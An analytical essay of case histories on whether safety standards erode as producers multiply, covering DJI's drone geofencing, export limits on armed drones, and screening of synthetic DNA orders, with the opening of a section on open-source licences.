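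### How DJI kept its drones away from airports

DJI's geofence was a map of restricted areas stored in software. The drone compared its GPS position with the map, warned the pilot near a restricted area and would not fly into it (Leswing, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, 2015). DJI started with airports in 2013. After a drone came down on the White House grounds, the company extended the map in 2015 and again in 2016 (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). The later versions also covered temporary restrictions, such as those above forest fires.

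Pilots with a good reason to fly in restricted zones could unlock many of them by registering a phone number and credit card. DJI kept a record of those who did, according to DroneLife. Others bypassed the geofence with software or hardware hacks.

Geofencing still stopped a lot of people. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News, recalled dozens of occasions when the team detected someone near a protected site turning a drone off and on, apparently puzzled that the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before the drone took off. Geofencing therefore worked mainly against careless or ignorant pilots. The risk they pose is proportional to their number, so geofencing was worth having even though some makers didn't offer it.

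DJI made most drones. In 2015 its hardware featured in 71 per cent of US government approvals for commercial drone use, according to Leswing. Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases* (2025) put its share of US hobby sales at an estimated 90 per cent. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that DJI's share rose, but they leave little doubt that it was dominant throughout the decade.

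DJI's rivals did less to restrict where their drones could fly. The American company 3D Robotics introduced its own geofence in November 2015 but stopped making consumer drones the following year. Hexo, a smaller company, supported the idea in principle without fully adopting it. Autel, another Chinese maker, for years sold drones without comparable no-fly zones, and dealers advertised this as an advantage. Commercial UAV News wrote that it knew of no other manufacturer that had gone as far as DJI.

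DJI kept the safeguard for more than a decade while competitors offered customers a way around it. This fits Olson's point that a very large member of a group may gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. If a drone had brought down an airliner, the public would probably have blamed drones in general, and DJI had the most sales to lose.

It also faced the threat of legislation. In 2015, after drones flew close to airliners at John F. Kennedy Airport three days in a row, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but the bill stalled. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer specialising in drones, told Leswing that the industry had recognised the calls for action and might be trying to hold off "draconian legislation".

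### Why DJI removed the geofence

DJI removed its no-fly zones in stages. It began with Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and added Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June, according to DJI (2025). The United States followed on 13 January 2025, and the rest of the European Union the same month. DJI extended the change to all its remaining markets from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025). Once pilots install the update, the app still warns them about restricted areas but no longer stops them from flying there.

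DJI mainly argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing in over ten years. They had instead adopted Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast its identity and position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also runs an automated system that can approve flights near airports immediately. Pilots with that approval, including emergency services, still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the drone. DJI's maps also didn't always match the FAA's, which left pilots unsure where they could fly.

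DJI also maintained that the system had "always been an educational" tool and never a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the company telling customers in 2015 that, by default, its drones would not take off in sensitive locations.

Brendan Schulman, who had led the system's development as DJI's head of policy, publicly criticised the removal, writing that substantial evidence over the years showed automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. An article in Commercial UAV News predicted more flights in restricted airspace and doubted that Remote ID could make up for the loss, partly because many owners of older drones probably don't comply with it. Remote ID also only helps the police find the pilot of a drone that is already in the air, whereas the geofence stopped the drone from taking off.

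DJI replied that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe, where it had made the change a year earlier. Neither DJI nor its critics offered a count of incursions before and after the removal, so it is uncertain how much the change has reduced safety.

In January 2025, the week before DJI removed its US geofence, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and damaged its wing, which put the aircraft out of action. The pilot later received 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and had to pay $156,000. Critics often mention the accident, but removing the geofence can't have caused it. If anything, the accident is evidence that the geofence could fail. It is also evidence against relying on Remote ID, because pilots can switch that off on drones that weigh less than 250 grams, such as this one. Engadget reported that the drone may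 not have been transmitting, and that the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

### Did competition wear the safeguard down?

If new producers had eroded this standard, DJI should have lost customers to makers without geofences and then given up its own. There is little sign of this. DJI still dominated the US hobby market when it removed the geofence, and one of the few rivals with a similar safeguard had left the market years earlier. Newcomers would have had to take nine-tenths of hobby sales to reduce the share of new hobby drones with geofences as much as DJI did with one software update. Some customers surely disliked the delays, and Autel's dealers hoped to win them over, but the dealers can't have won many.

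A better explanation is that DJI had less to gain from geofencing in 2024 than in 2015, when it could help the company avoid compulsory rules. By 2024 regulators had imposed registration and Remote ID anyway and showed no interest in requiring geofences, so DJI's customers bore more of the inconvenience. The timing fits quite well in the European Union, where Remote ID became compulsory for most new drones in January 2024, and in the United States, where the FAA began to enforce it that March. It fits badly in Britain, where DJI removed the geofence two years before the first Remote ID rules took effect.

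Politics might also have played a part. The US government had been restricting DJI for years, and some people suspected DJI of retaliating. DJI denied this, and its denial is more plausible because the change began in Europe. heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* (2025) left the question open. Even without any wish to retaliate, a company that expected to lose the American market had less reason to spend money on American goodwill.

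DJI's geofence is therefore evidence against the idea that safeguards erode mainly because the number of producers grows. It depended on DJI alone and lasted as long as DJI had a reason to keep it.

### The limits on exporting armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an understanding among seven governments and now has 35 members. It isn't a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties. Its strictest category covers any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because they were worried about nuclear weapons and estimated that a simple nuclear warhead would weigh that much. Members agree to a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export anything in this category. They decide case by case whether to export smaller systems.

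The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry well over a tonne, falls in the strict category, but Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, does not. Turkey has been a member of the regime since 1997, although Sandboxx lists it with Israel and China as a producer outside it. Turkey was able to become a leading exporter of armed drones without leaving because its best-selling model was too small for the strictest rule to apply. Israel and China are outside the regime, but both have said that they follow at least some of the guidelines.

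In October 2016 the United States and more than 40 other governments issued a joint declaration on armed drones. It called on exporters to consider the buyer's record on human rights and international law, and to be more open about sales. It was not binding, and neither China nor Israel signed. More governments supported the declaration than belonged to the older regime, but most of them had no armed drones to sell, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much of the supply it covered.

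The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that the number of countries with military drones had risen from about 40 in 2005 to more than 75, and that over 50 countries were developing them. Armed drones were much rarer. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, when China entered the export market. They counted another 18 countries that obtained them between 2011 and 2019. The number of owners is an imperfect guide to the number of producers, since one exporter can supply many countries.

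The United States loosened its own policy after these suppliers appeared. In 2018 it proposed that the regime relax its rule for slower drones, but the members didn't agree. In July 2020 it began on its own to treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The Reaper is far slower than that. Washington said it was using its national discretion and hoped that all the other members would adopt the same standard, Janes reported. The Biden administration kept the policy.

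In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The United States had weakened the standard by reinterpreting it, without changing the text or leaving the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* notes that the United States also repeated its commitment to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

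This history supports the hypothesis better than the geofence does. Outside suppliers entered the market and sold to customers the Americans had refused, and the Americans then relaxed their rule. Sandboxx expected the 2025 change to help American manufacturers compete with Israel, Turkey and China. But competition doesn't explain everything, because the Saudi purchase could form part of a $142 billion arms deal, which would have given the Americans a reason to relax the rule even without competitors. There was also a reasonable argument that a rule written for nuclear missiles had never suited slow, reusable aircraft. The first American change came about nine years after China entered the market, so the restraint was not especially fragile.

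US controls on ordinary commercial drones changed for a similar reason. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that now runs these controls, dropped the licence requirement for drones that fly for less than an hour when they are exported to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, because such drones had "broad foreign availability". In August it raised the main threshold from 30 minutes of flight to three hours. DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) reports the Bureau's reasoning that the old limit burdened American companies without achieving much, because universities openly taught the necessary knowledge and open-source communities shared it.

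Officials gave foreign supply as the reason for loosening the drone rules, though they had played it down when they loosened the encryption rules. Exporters still need a licence to sell even short-range drones to military users in China, Russia and several other countries, so the government now relies more on checking the customer than on restricting the product.

### Open-source autopilots and the war in Ukraine

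A drone needs an autopilot, a program that reads the motion sensors and adjusts the motors many times a second. Writing one used to take a team of specialists. Since around 2009, hobbyists and engineers have developed a free one called ArduPilot. Another free autopilot, PX4, came out of a Swiss university soon afterwards. Either runs on a circuit board that costs from tens to a few hundred dollars. With motors, batteries and a frame from online shops, a skilled amateur can build a drone that no manufacturer controls.

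ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct under which they will not knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon. But the licence lets anybody use the code for any purpose, and the developers can't take back a copy. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. The news site 404 Media reported that the drones ran on ArduPilot.

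DJI had more power to refuse, and tried to use that power. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister asked the company to block Russian forces from using its drones. DJI answered that it could geofence all of Ukraine if the government formally asked, but that a geofence would also stop Ukrainian pilots and would miss any drone whose owner hadn't updated the software. On 26 April it suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine, and said it wanted to help ensure nobody used its drones in combat.

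Both armies kept flying large numbers of DJI drones, which volunteers and traders bought in other countries and brought in. In March 2023 the New York Times, citing Russian customs records, reported that nearly 70 Chinese exporters had sold 26 brands of Chinese drone to Russia since the invasion. DJI was still among them, and Autel was the second-largest brand. The suspension failed partly because rivals kept selling, as the hypothesis would predict. But resale would have defeated it even if DJI had been the only producer, because drones are small, cheap and easy to carry over a border. Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026) reports that DJI still says it has taken active steps to prevent combat use.

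Ukraine also learned to make its own drones, and by 2024 its workshops were producing more than a million a year, most of them small and disposable. This is about as low as entry costs can get for a weapon, and it meant that DJI's refusal could no longer matter much. But the workshops depended heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. American companies also rely on foreign parts, including motors, speed controllers and lithium-ion batteries, according to the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026). China's government, which has restricted exports of some drones and parts since 2023, may therefore be a stronger gatekeeper than any drone company, because it can influence thousands of small workshops at once, as long as they can't find the parts elsewhere.

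### The US campaign against DJI

The US government has meanwhile tried to reduce DJI's dominance. It worries that the drones could send data to China and that the US relies too much on foreign suppliers, concerns that have little to do with flight safety. The Pentagon put DJI on a list of Chinese military companies in 2022. DJI sued, and lost in 2025, but in August 2026 an appeals court ordered the lower court to reconsider, as AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026) reported.

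The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it, is a bigger obstacle. Congress had given the government a year to examine DJI's products. DJI wrote to five agencies asking them to begin, but none did, according to DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026). On 22 December 2025 the FCC barred approval of all new foreign-made drone models, and it later added exceptions. DJI challenged the decision in court in February 2026. DroneLife (2026) points out that the court ruling on the Pentagon's list does not lift the FCC's restrictions.

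People can keep flying the drones they own, and shops can still sell older models. But in July 2026 the FCC (2026) asked for comments on banning sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, which would include any with a thermal camera. Some 98.6 per cent of respondents opposed the ban, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, and even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, did not fully endorse it. Since 3 September importers have also paid tariffs of 25 per cent on most small foreign drones and 100 per cent on large ones and those with thermal cameras, with lower rates for drones from some allies.

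The FCC also suspects several companies of selling DJI products under their own brands, according to *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* (Moon, 2026). If the FCC is right, counting brands overstates the number of producers, much as counting copies of TrueCrypt did for encryption.

None of these measures requires drones to stay away from airports, and they may make it harder to bring back a voluntary safeguard that keeps them away. The FCC says that more than $4 billion has gone to American drone companies and related manufacturers since December 2025. If those companies take over DJI's customers, no single firm will be able to put a geofence in nine out of ten hobby drones, as DJI once did. Several competitors would have to agree to install them.

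## Case history: screening of synthetic DNA orders

A biologist who needs a gene can enter its sequence on a company's website, pay by credit card and receive the DNA by express mail. Short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos, can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces take about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, a US consortium of engineering biologists. Nearly all customers want the DNA for ordinary research, but a few might want it to build a pathogen.

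Companies compare ordered sequences with those of known pathogens, usually with software that passes close matches to a human expert, and check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Japanese government laboratory's order in July 2009 for 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The supplier, Blue Heron of Washington state, reviewed the order, judged it legitimate and filled it. By then, Blue Heron had flagged many pathogen sequences but had never found a customer with malicious intent. A company can therefore pay for screening for years without seeing any benefit.

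### Rival codes

In 2006 the Guardian, a British newspaper, bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not adequately vetted the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) counts this among the episodes that led the industry to adopt common screening rules. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium, the industry's first joint effort, relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive for lack of staff rather than because of new competitors.

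Five German companies formed a second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in 2007 and drafted a code of conduct. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, with no human expert involved. This would have caught less than existing methods. Stephen Maurer, a Berkeley lawyer who had helped to write the German code, called the dispute "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in a news story that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted.

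Other companies objected, and by September the two companies had backed off. In November, soon after the IASB finished its code, they joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol kept review by human experts. Members had to screen every gene order, refuse any that encoded an infectious virus or working toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents, and keep records for eight years. The two codes were nearly identical in substance, but the IASB had let any interested company help draft its code, while the IGSC's founders wrote theirs in secret. Smaller companies worried that they would have no say in later changes.

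In this dispute, the pressure to weaken screening came from the two largest of the about 50 companies in the world that made gene-length DNA at the time. This fits poorly with the idea that small firms undercut standards that big established firms defend.

Maurer (2017), in *The New Self-Governance*, argues that large pharmaceutical buyers played an important part in the outcome. AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, attended the meeting where the German group revised its code. It plainly wanted suppliers to regulate themselves but carefully avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. Within weeks, two large Chinese suppliers announced that they would comply too, presumably to keep their access to western markets and big drug companies. Buyers may have acted as gatekeepers here, but the evidence is thin. Maurer took part in these events and is inferring the Chinese companies'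 motives, and AstraZeneca could hardly enforce a standard it had declined to specify.

The US government then weakened the incentive to go further. Only days after the IGSC's announcement, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft voluntary guidance, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). The draft relied on computer comparison alone, which was cheaper and less capable than the screening the companies had just agreed to do. According to Maurer, American suppliers had lobbied heavily for it. Many executives then argued that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks about further private standards essentially stopped.

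### Cheaper DNA and more suppliers

In 2002 microbiologists spent $300,000 to synthesise the genome of poliovirus. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The genome has about 7,500 bases, so the cost fell from around $40 per base to less than 14 cents. The 2002 figure may include laboratory work as well as materials, but the drop would still be very large.

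The number of companies that make gene-length DNA has grown from about 50 in 2010 to roughly 200. Based on IFP's percentages, about 66 of these are in China, 50 in the United States and 22 in the European Union. If the two counts used similar definitions, the United States now has about as many as the whole world had in 2010. Making long DNA with few errors still takes sophisticated chemistry and quality control, which keeps some companies out of the market. Short oligos are easier to make, and up to five times as many companies make them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) counts more than 700 companies in a broader tally, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that includes resellers and makers of benchtop machines.

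Benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could lower entry costs much further. Few laboratories had them in 2026, according to IFP, but the sequences they can print are getting longer. A manufacturer could still enforce screening in every laboratory that buys its machines by designing them to print only sequences that a screening service has approved. IFP argues that building this in now would be far easier than retrofitting thousands of machines later, yet it knew of nobody working on the problem full-time.

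### What a check costs

Software for checking sequences is no longer a serious expense. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools, and IFP thinks no supplier can credibly claim that checking sequences costs too much. Checking customers costs more, because somebody has to look up their publications, their institutions and any sanctions against them. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

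IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* warns that screening takes a growing share of costs as DNA gets cheaper, making it harder for companies that screen to compete with those that don't.

| Price of the order | Share taken by a human check | Share taken by an AI-assisted check |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $210 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| $70 | 20.1% | 1.7% |
| $35 | 40.1% | 3.4% |

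The first price is Maurer's figure for the average order around 2009, and $70 to $210 is IFP's range for a typical gene-length order today. The two aren't fully comparable, because a $10,000 order probably contained many genes. The last row shows what would happen if the price of a $70 order halved.

Expert review of suspicious sequences has become more expensive relative to the price of an order too. Under the German code, a biologist with a PhD might spend up to two hours on an order. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, two hours would cost $100, which is 1 per cent of a $10,000 order but more than the price of a $70 one. If one order in a hundred needs such a review, the average cost is only $1 per order.

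Repeat customers also lower the cost of screening per order. If a laboratory places ten orders and the supplier checks it once, the human check costs $1.40 per order, or 2 per cent of a $70 order. The burden is therefore heaviest for suppliers whose customers buy only once, which probably includes many newcomers. AI-assisted checks relieve the cost pressure for some time, since order prices would have to fall about twelvefold before these checks took as large a share of the price as human checks do now.

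A standard that adds a few per cent to costs can survive. American air passengers pay $5.60 per one-way trip for security, about 2 per cent of the average domestic fare, and IFP notes that the industry absorbed this without controversy. But every airline has to collect the fee, whereas a DNA supplier that screens may be competing with suppliers that don't.

### What the 80 per cent measures

The 80 per cent in the IGSC's founding announcement was a share of capacity, but other accounts soon described it differently. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (European Biotechnology Science and Industry News, 2009) called it a share of the synthetic DNA market, and the trade magazine GEN called it a share of all synthesised genes. These shares can differ a lot, because capacity includes what a company could make but doesn't sell, and a company that charges high prices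 has a larger share of sales than of genes.

Technology Networks' *IDT Presents at Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues* reports that Integrated DNA Technologies gave the US commission the same figure, again as a share of capacity. According to the later description that SynBioBeta reprinted, the consortium had "grown to represent" approximately 80 per cent since 2009, but it had already claimed 80 per cent at its launch. Either its share had fallen and recovered, or one of the estimates was imprecise. In 2026 AEI wrote more cautiously that the consortium represented the majority of capacity.

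*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports from IBBIS data that only 69 of more than 700 suppliers, less than 10 per cent, have publicly identifiable screening. The share that screens is probably higher, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it. The count also gives a small reseller the same weight as a company that makes thousands of genes a day, so estimates that screening covers about 80 per cent of capacity and 10 per cent of companies could both be roughly right.

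Monrad and colleagues define their 2030 goal as a share of companies. If it applies to all 700 companies, about 560 would have to screen, roughly eight times as many as visibly do now.

### How much does partial coverage help?

IFP bases its target partly on a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, someone who wants dangerous DNA may give up beforehand, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or get caught. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10 to 20 per cent barely reduces the risk, but above 50 or 60 per cent the risk falls quickly.

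A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the curve has this shape. In it, the buyer picks suppliers at random, and suppliers that screen refuse the order nine times out of ten. After each refusal, the police stop the buyer half the time; otherwise the buyer tries again. The chance of eventually getting the DNA is 95 per cent when a tenth of suppliers screen, 90 per cent when a fifth do, 71 per cent at half and 44 per cent at four-fifths. Each extra supplier that screens helps more than the last, because a buyer who has to make several attempts risks arrest several times. But if the police never follow up a refusal, a persistent buyer eventually succeeds at any of these levels.

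All this assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. IFP defends the assumption with the example of LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted it, though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. But car thieves steal repeatedly, so even a small risk of being caught each time adds up, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once. IFP's own model, in which low coverage is nearly useless, seems a better guide than LoJack.

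Concealing which suppliers screen also keeps honest customers, such as universities, from enforcing the standard by buying only from those that do. When the US government made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of research funding, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, offered a list of suppliers that had attested to compliance. IFP warns that such lists also show people who want to avoid screening which suppliers to try. A law that applies to every supplier in a country mostly avoids this problem.

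### Test purchases and software tests

Coverage figures count companies that have promised to screen or appear to screen, but researchers have also tested what suppliers do. In a test described by Zakaria and colleagues, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. These included 12 of the 13 IGSC members (92 per cent) and 24 of the 25 other suppliers (96 per cent), but the sample is too small for that difference to be significant.

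The result is alarming, but there is reason for caution. According to IFP, there was heated debate over the methods of a 2025 study that had a similar finding and may be the same test. IFP's writers had also reviewed evidence from three unpublished studies, one of which they had worked on, and thought these confirmed that screening across the industry was inadequate. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers withheld the studies to avoid revealing weaknesses in screening.

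The members likely did poorly partly because nobody had to test them again. A company had to demonstrate its screening when it joined the consortium, but afterwards it only promised to follow the protocol, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Companies may also have followed their rules and shipped anyway because the rules had gaps. The test can't show whether members were careless or the protocol was weak, but in either case membership offered little protection against this customer.

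Other tests have looked at the software alone. A Microsoft-led team reported in Science in 2025 that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening programs failed to recognise. Developers have since patched the programs. In laboratory experiments with a few harmless proteins, the altered versions didn't reliably keep their function, so IFP doesn't currently consider this the most urgent problem. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four patched programs on shorter pieces of such sequences. Two detected them robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades.

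Screening software can improve even as suppliers multiply, because many companies can install the same patch. But a patch does nothing for companies that don't screen, and it wouldn't have helped much with the fictitious organisation if the companies had recognised the sequences but failed to question the customer.

### From guidance to law

In December 2006, a US federal advisory board recommended requiring suppliers to screen orders. The government chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it feared that regulation would slow research and disadvantage American suppliers against foreign ones, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. HHS issued the final guidance in October 2010 and updated it in 2023 to also ask makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers to check sequences and customers, according to ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

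California tried to turn the private standard into law sooner. A 2021 bill would have required suppliers in the state to belong to the IGSC or prove that their screening was at least as strict, according to LegiScan's *CA AB70*. The Assembly approved the final text 67 to 0, but the governor vetoed it.

Under a framework the White House issued in 2024, researchers with federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attested to screening orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages. From April 2025 suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 bases, and from October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50. But on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also wanted to extend screening to research without federal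 funding, which accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and still covers only federally funded buyers. In other respects it is much stricter. NTI explains that suppliers can no longer simply attest to their own compliance. They must use a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will send test orders. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about these machines because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. The policy takes full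 effect in October 2027.

Two bills in Congress would go further. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Companies would also face audits and fines of up to $750,000 (PolicyRisk, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026). A House bill followed in August.

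California passed its own law, AB 1864, without waiting for Congress. The law, signed into effect on 30 September 2026, requires suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to follow a screening framework based on federal standards (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). The penalty may be too small to matter. In the May version of the bill it was at most $1,000 (California Senate Committee on Health, *AB 1864*, 2026), which is less than a company would save by skipping 72 human customer checks.

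Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and IFP reports that the government has since made mandatory screening a priority. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules, under which member states would audit companies and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt them in 2027. China, which has about a third of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, has no national screening policy, although large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to the IGSC.

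Foreign suppliers may still follow American rules to keep American customers, who buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is clearer evidence of buyers enforcing a standard than AstraZeneca's attendance at a meeting, but these buyers were responding to a government funding rule.

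### Who wants binding rules?

Many of the companies that would have to obey a screening law support one. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, endorsed earlier bills in Congress. According to IFP, suppliers that screen have repeatedly asked governments to make competition fairer, because they bear costs that their competitors avoid. The preamble to the new US policy also acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which scientists, technologists and former officials published in GEN in June 2026, calls for a mandate.

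Such requests are consistent with free riders making the voluntary standard harder to sustain, but they may also reflect commercial interest. A company that already screens loses little from a mandate, while its smaller rivals have to start paying for screening. Mehta and Hopkins support mandatory screening but warn that it could entrench large companies, which find compliance easier. AEI argues that uniform standards would instead help prevent regulators from favouring incumbents. The outcome probably depends on whether small suppliers can use free software and cheap customer checks or have to build their own systems.

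Mandatory screening also faces practical objections. Issues in Science and Technology argued around 2010 that regulation would take too long to write and would be hard to update as the technology advanced. It also warned that rules for the United States alone might drive illicit customers to foreign suppliers. Zakaria and colleagues favour wider screening but fear that very demanding standards would discourage suppliers in poorer countries from screening at all. They would rather begin with basic checks and tighten them over time. A mandate also has to be enforced, and Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the new US policy, doubts that NIST will get the money for its new duties.

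IFP cites an estimate that Britain would gain £3.50 for every £1 spent on mandatory screening, mainly by avoiding pandemics. Any such estimate depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one. No one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so there are no past cases from which to estimate either probability.

### Did the standard erode?

The voluntary standard hasn't collapsed. The IGSC grew from five members to 23 by 2022. In *Sequence Screening*, Blue Heron, now part of Eurofins, still advertises its IGSC membership. Official expectations have also become stricter. Draft guidance in 2009 covered sequences of more than 200 bases, while a 2026 policy starts at 50.

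The consortium's coverage may not have fallen. Its founders were about 10 per cent of the companies making gene-length DNA, and 23 members would be about 12 per cent of the 200 that exist now. This comparison is rough, because the membership figure is four years older than the count of companies and some members may make only short DNA. But if the consortium's estimates of its capacity are also about right, its share of both companies and capacity stayed roughly level while the number of producers quadrupled. That counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which entry alone shrinks a standard's share of the industry.

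The number of companies outside the consortium rose from about 45 to perhaps 180. This may have increased the risk less than it seems, because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Some companies outside the consortium do screen, but a few firms were already refusing to in the mid-2000s, before most of today's suppliers existed. The growth in suppliers would matter more if it made lax ones easier to find, or if consortium members relaxed their own checks to compete with them.

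There is little direct evidence that consortium members have weakened their screening. The influenza test suggests that their screening was poor, but without a similar test from the consortium's early years, we can't tell whether it got worse. The lack of retesting could explain poor screening at least as well as competition does. Responsible Care had a similar weakness in its first decade, when chemical companies assessed their own progress. Zakaria and colleagues argue that suppliers with little or no screening may win customers through lower prices and faster delivery. Falling DNA prices make that plausible, but data on sales lost to these suppliers would be much stronger evidence than complaints from companies that screen carefully.

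## Case history: open-source software and open AI models

Anyone with a computer can copy an open-source program, alter it and publish the result at almost no cost. Rules about what people may do with the software have fared badly, but growth in the number of producers does not by itself make every standard fail. Several rules that protect users from careless or malicious producers have held for years, mostly where a few organisations could refuse work that broke them.

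### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Most programmers call software open source only if its licence meets ten criteria set by the Open Source Initiative, a US non-profit. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the reasons for them. A licence must not exclude any person or group, or forbid use in any field, such as business or genetic research, because the Initiative wanted commercial users to join in. A licence may remind users of export laws but can't itself require users to obey them. A programmer who wants to keep a program away from arms makers therefore has to give up the open-source label.

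In 2019 the programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke challenged this with the Hippocratic License, which lets people use software freely unless they "actively and knowingly endanger, harm, or otherwise threaten" others in violation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Third Bit's *First Do No Harm* (2019) announced that one project, TidyBlocks, had adopted it. Bruce Perens, a co-founder of the Open Source Initiative, objected that the licence did not meet the Open Source Definition, and Ehmke called the definition "horribly dated", according to Boing Boing (2019).

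Businesses had a practical reason to avoid the licence. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned that a company could break it by building the software into a tool for customers, if one of those customers violated people's privacy. The Turing Way's *Ethical Source*, part of an online handbook for researchers, describes the adoption of such licences as relatively limited. In a message quoted in DeVault's *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses* (2020), Ehmke acknowledged that many people in the movement's working group did not think licensing was the best strategy.

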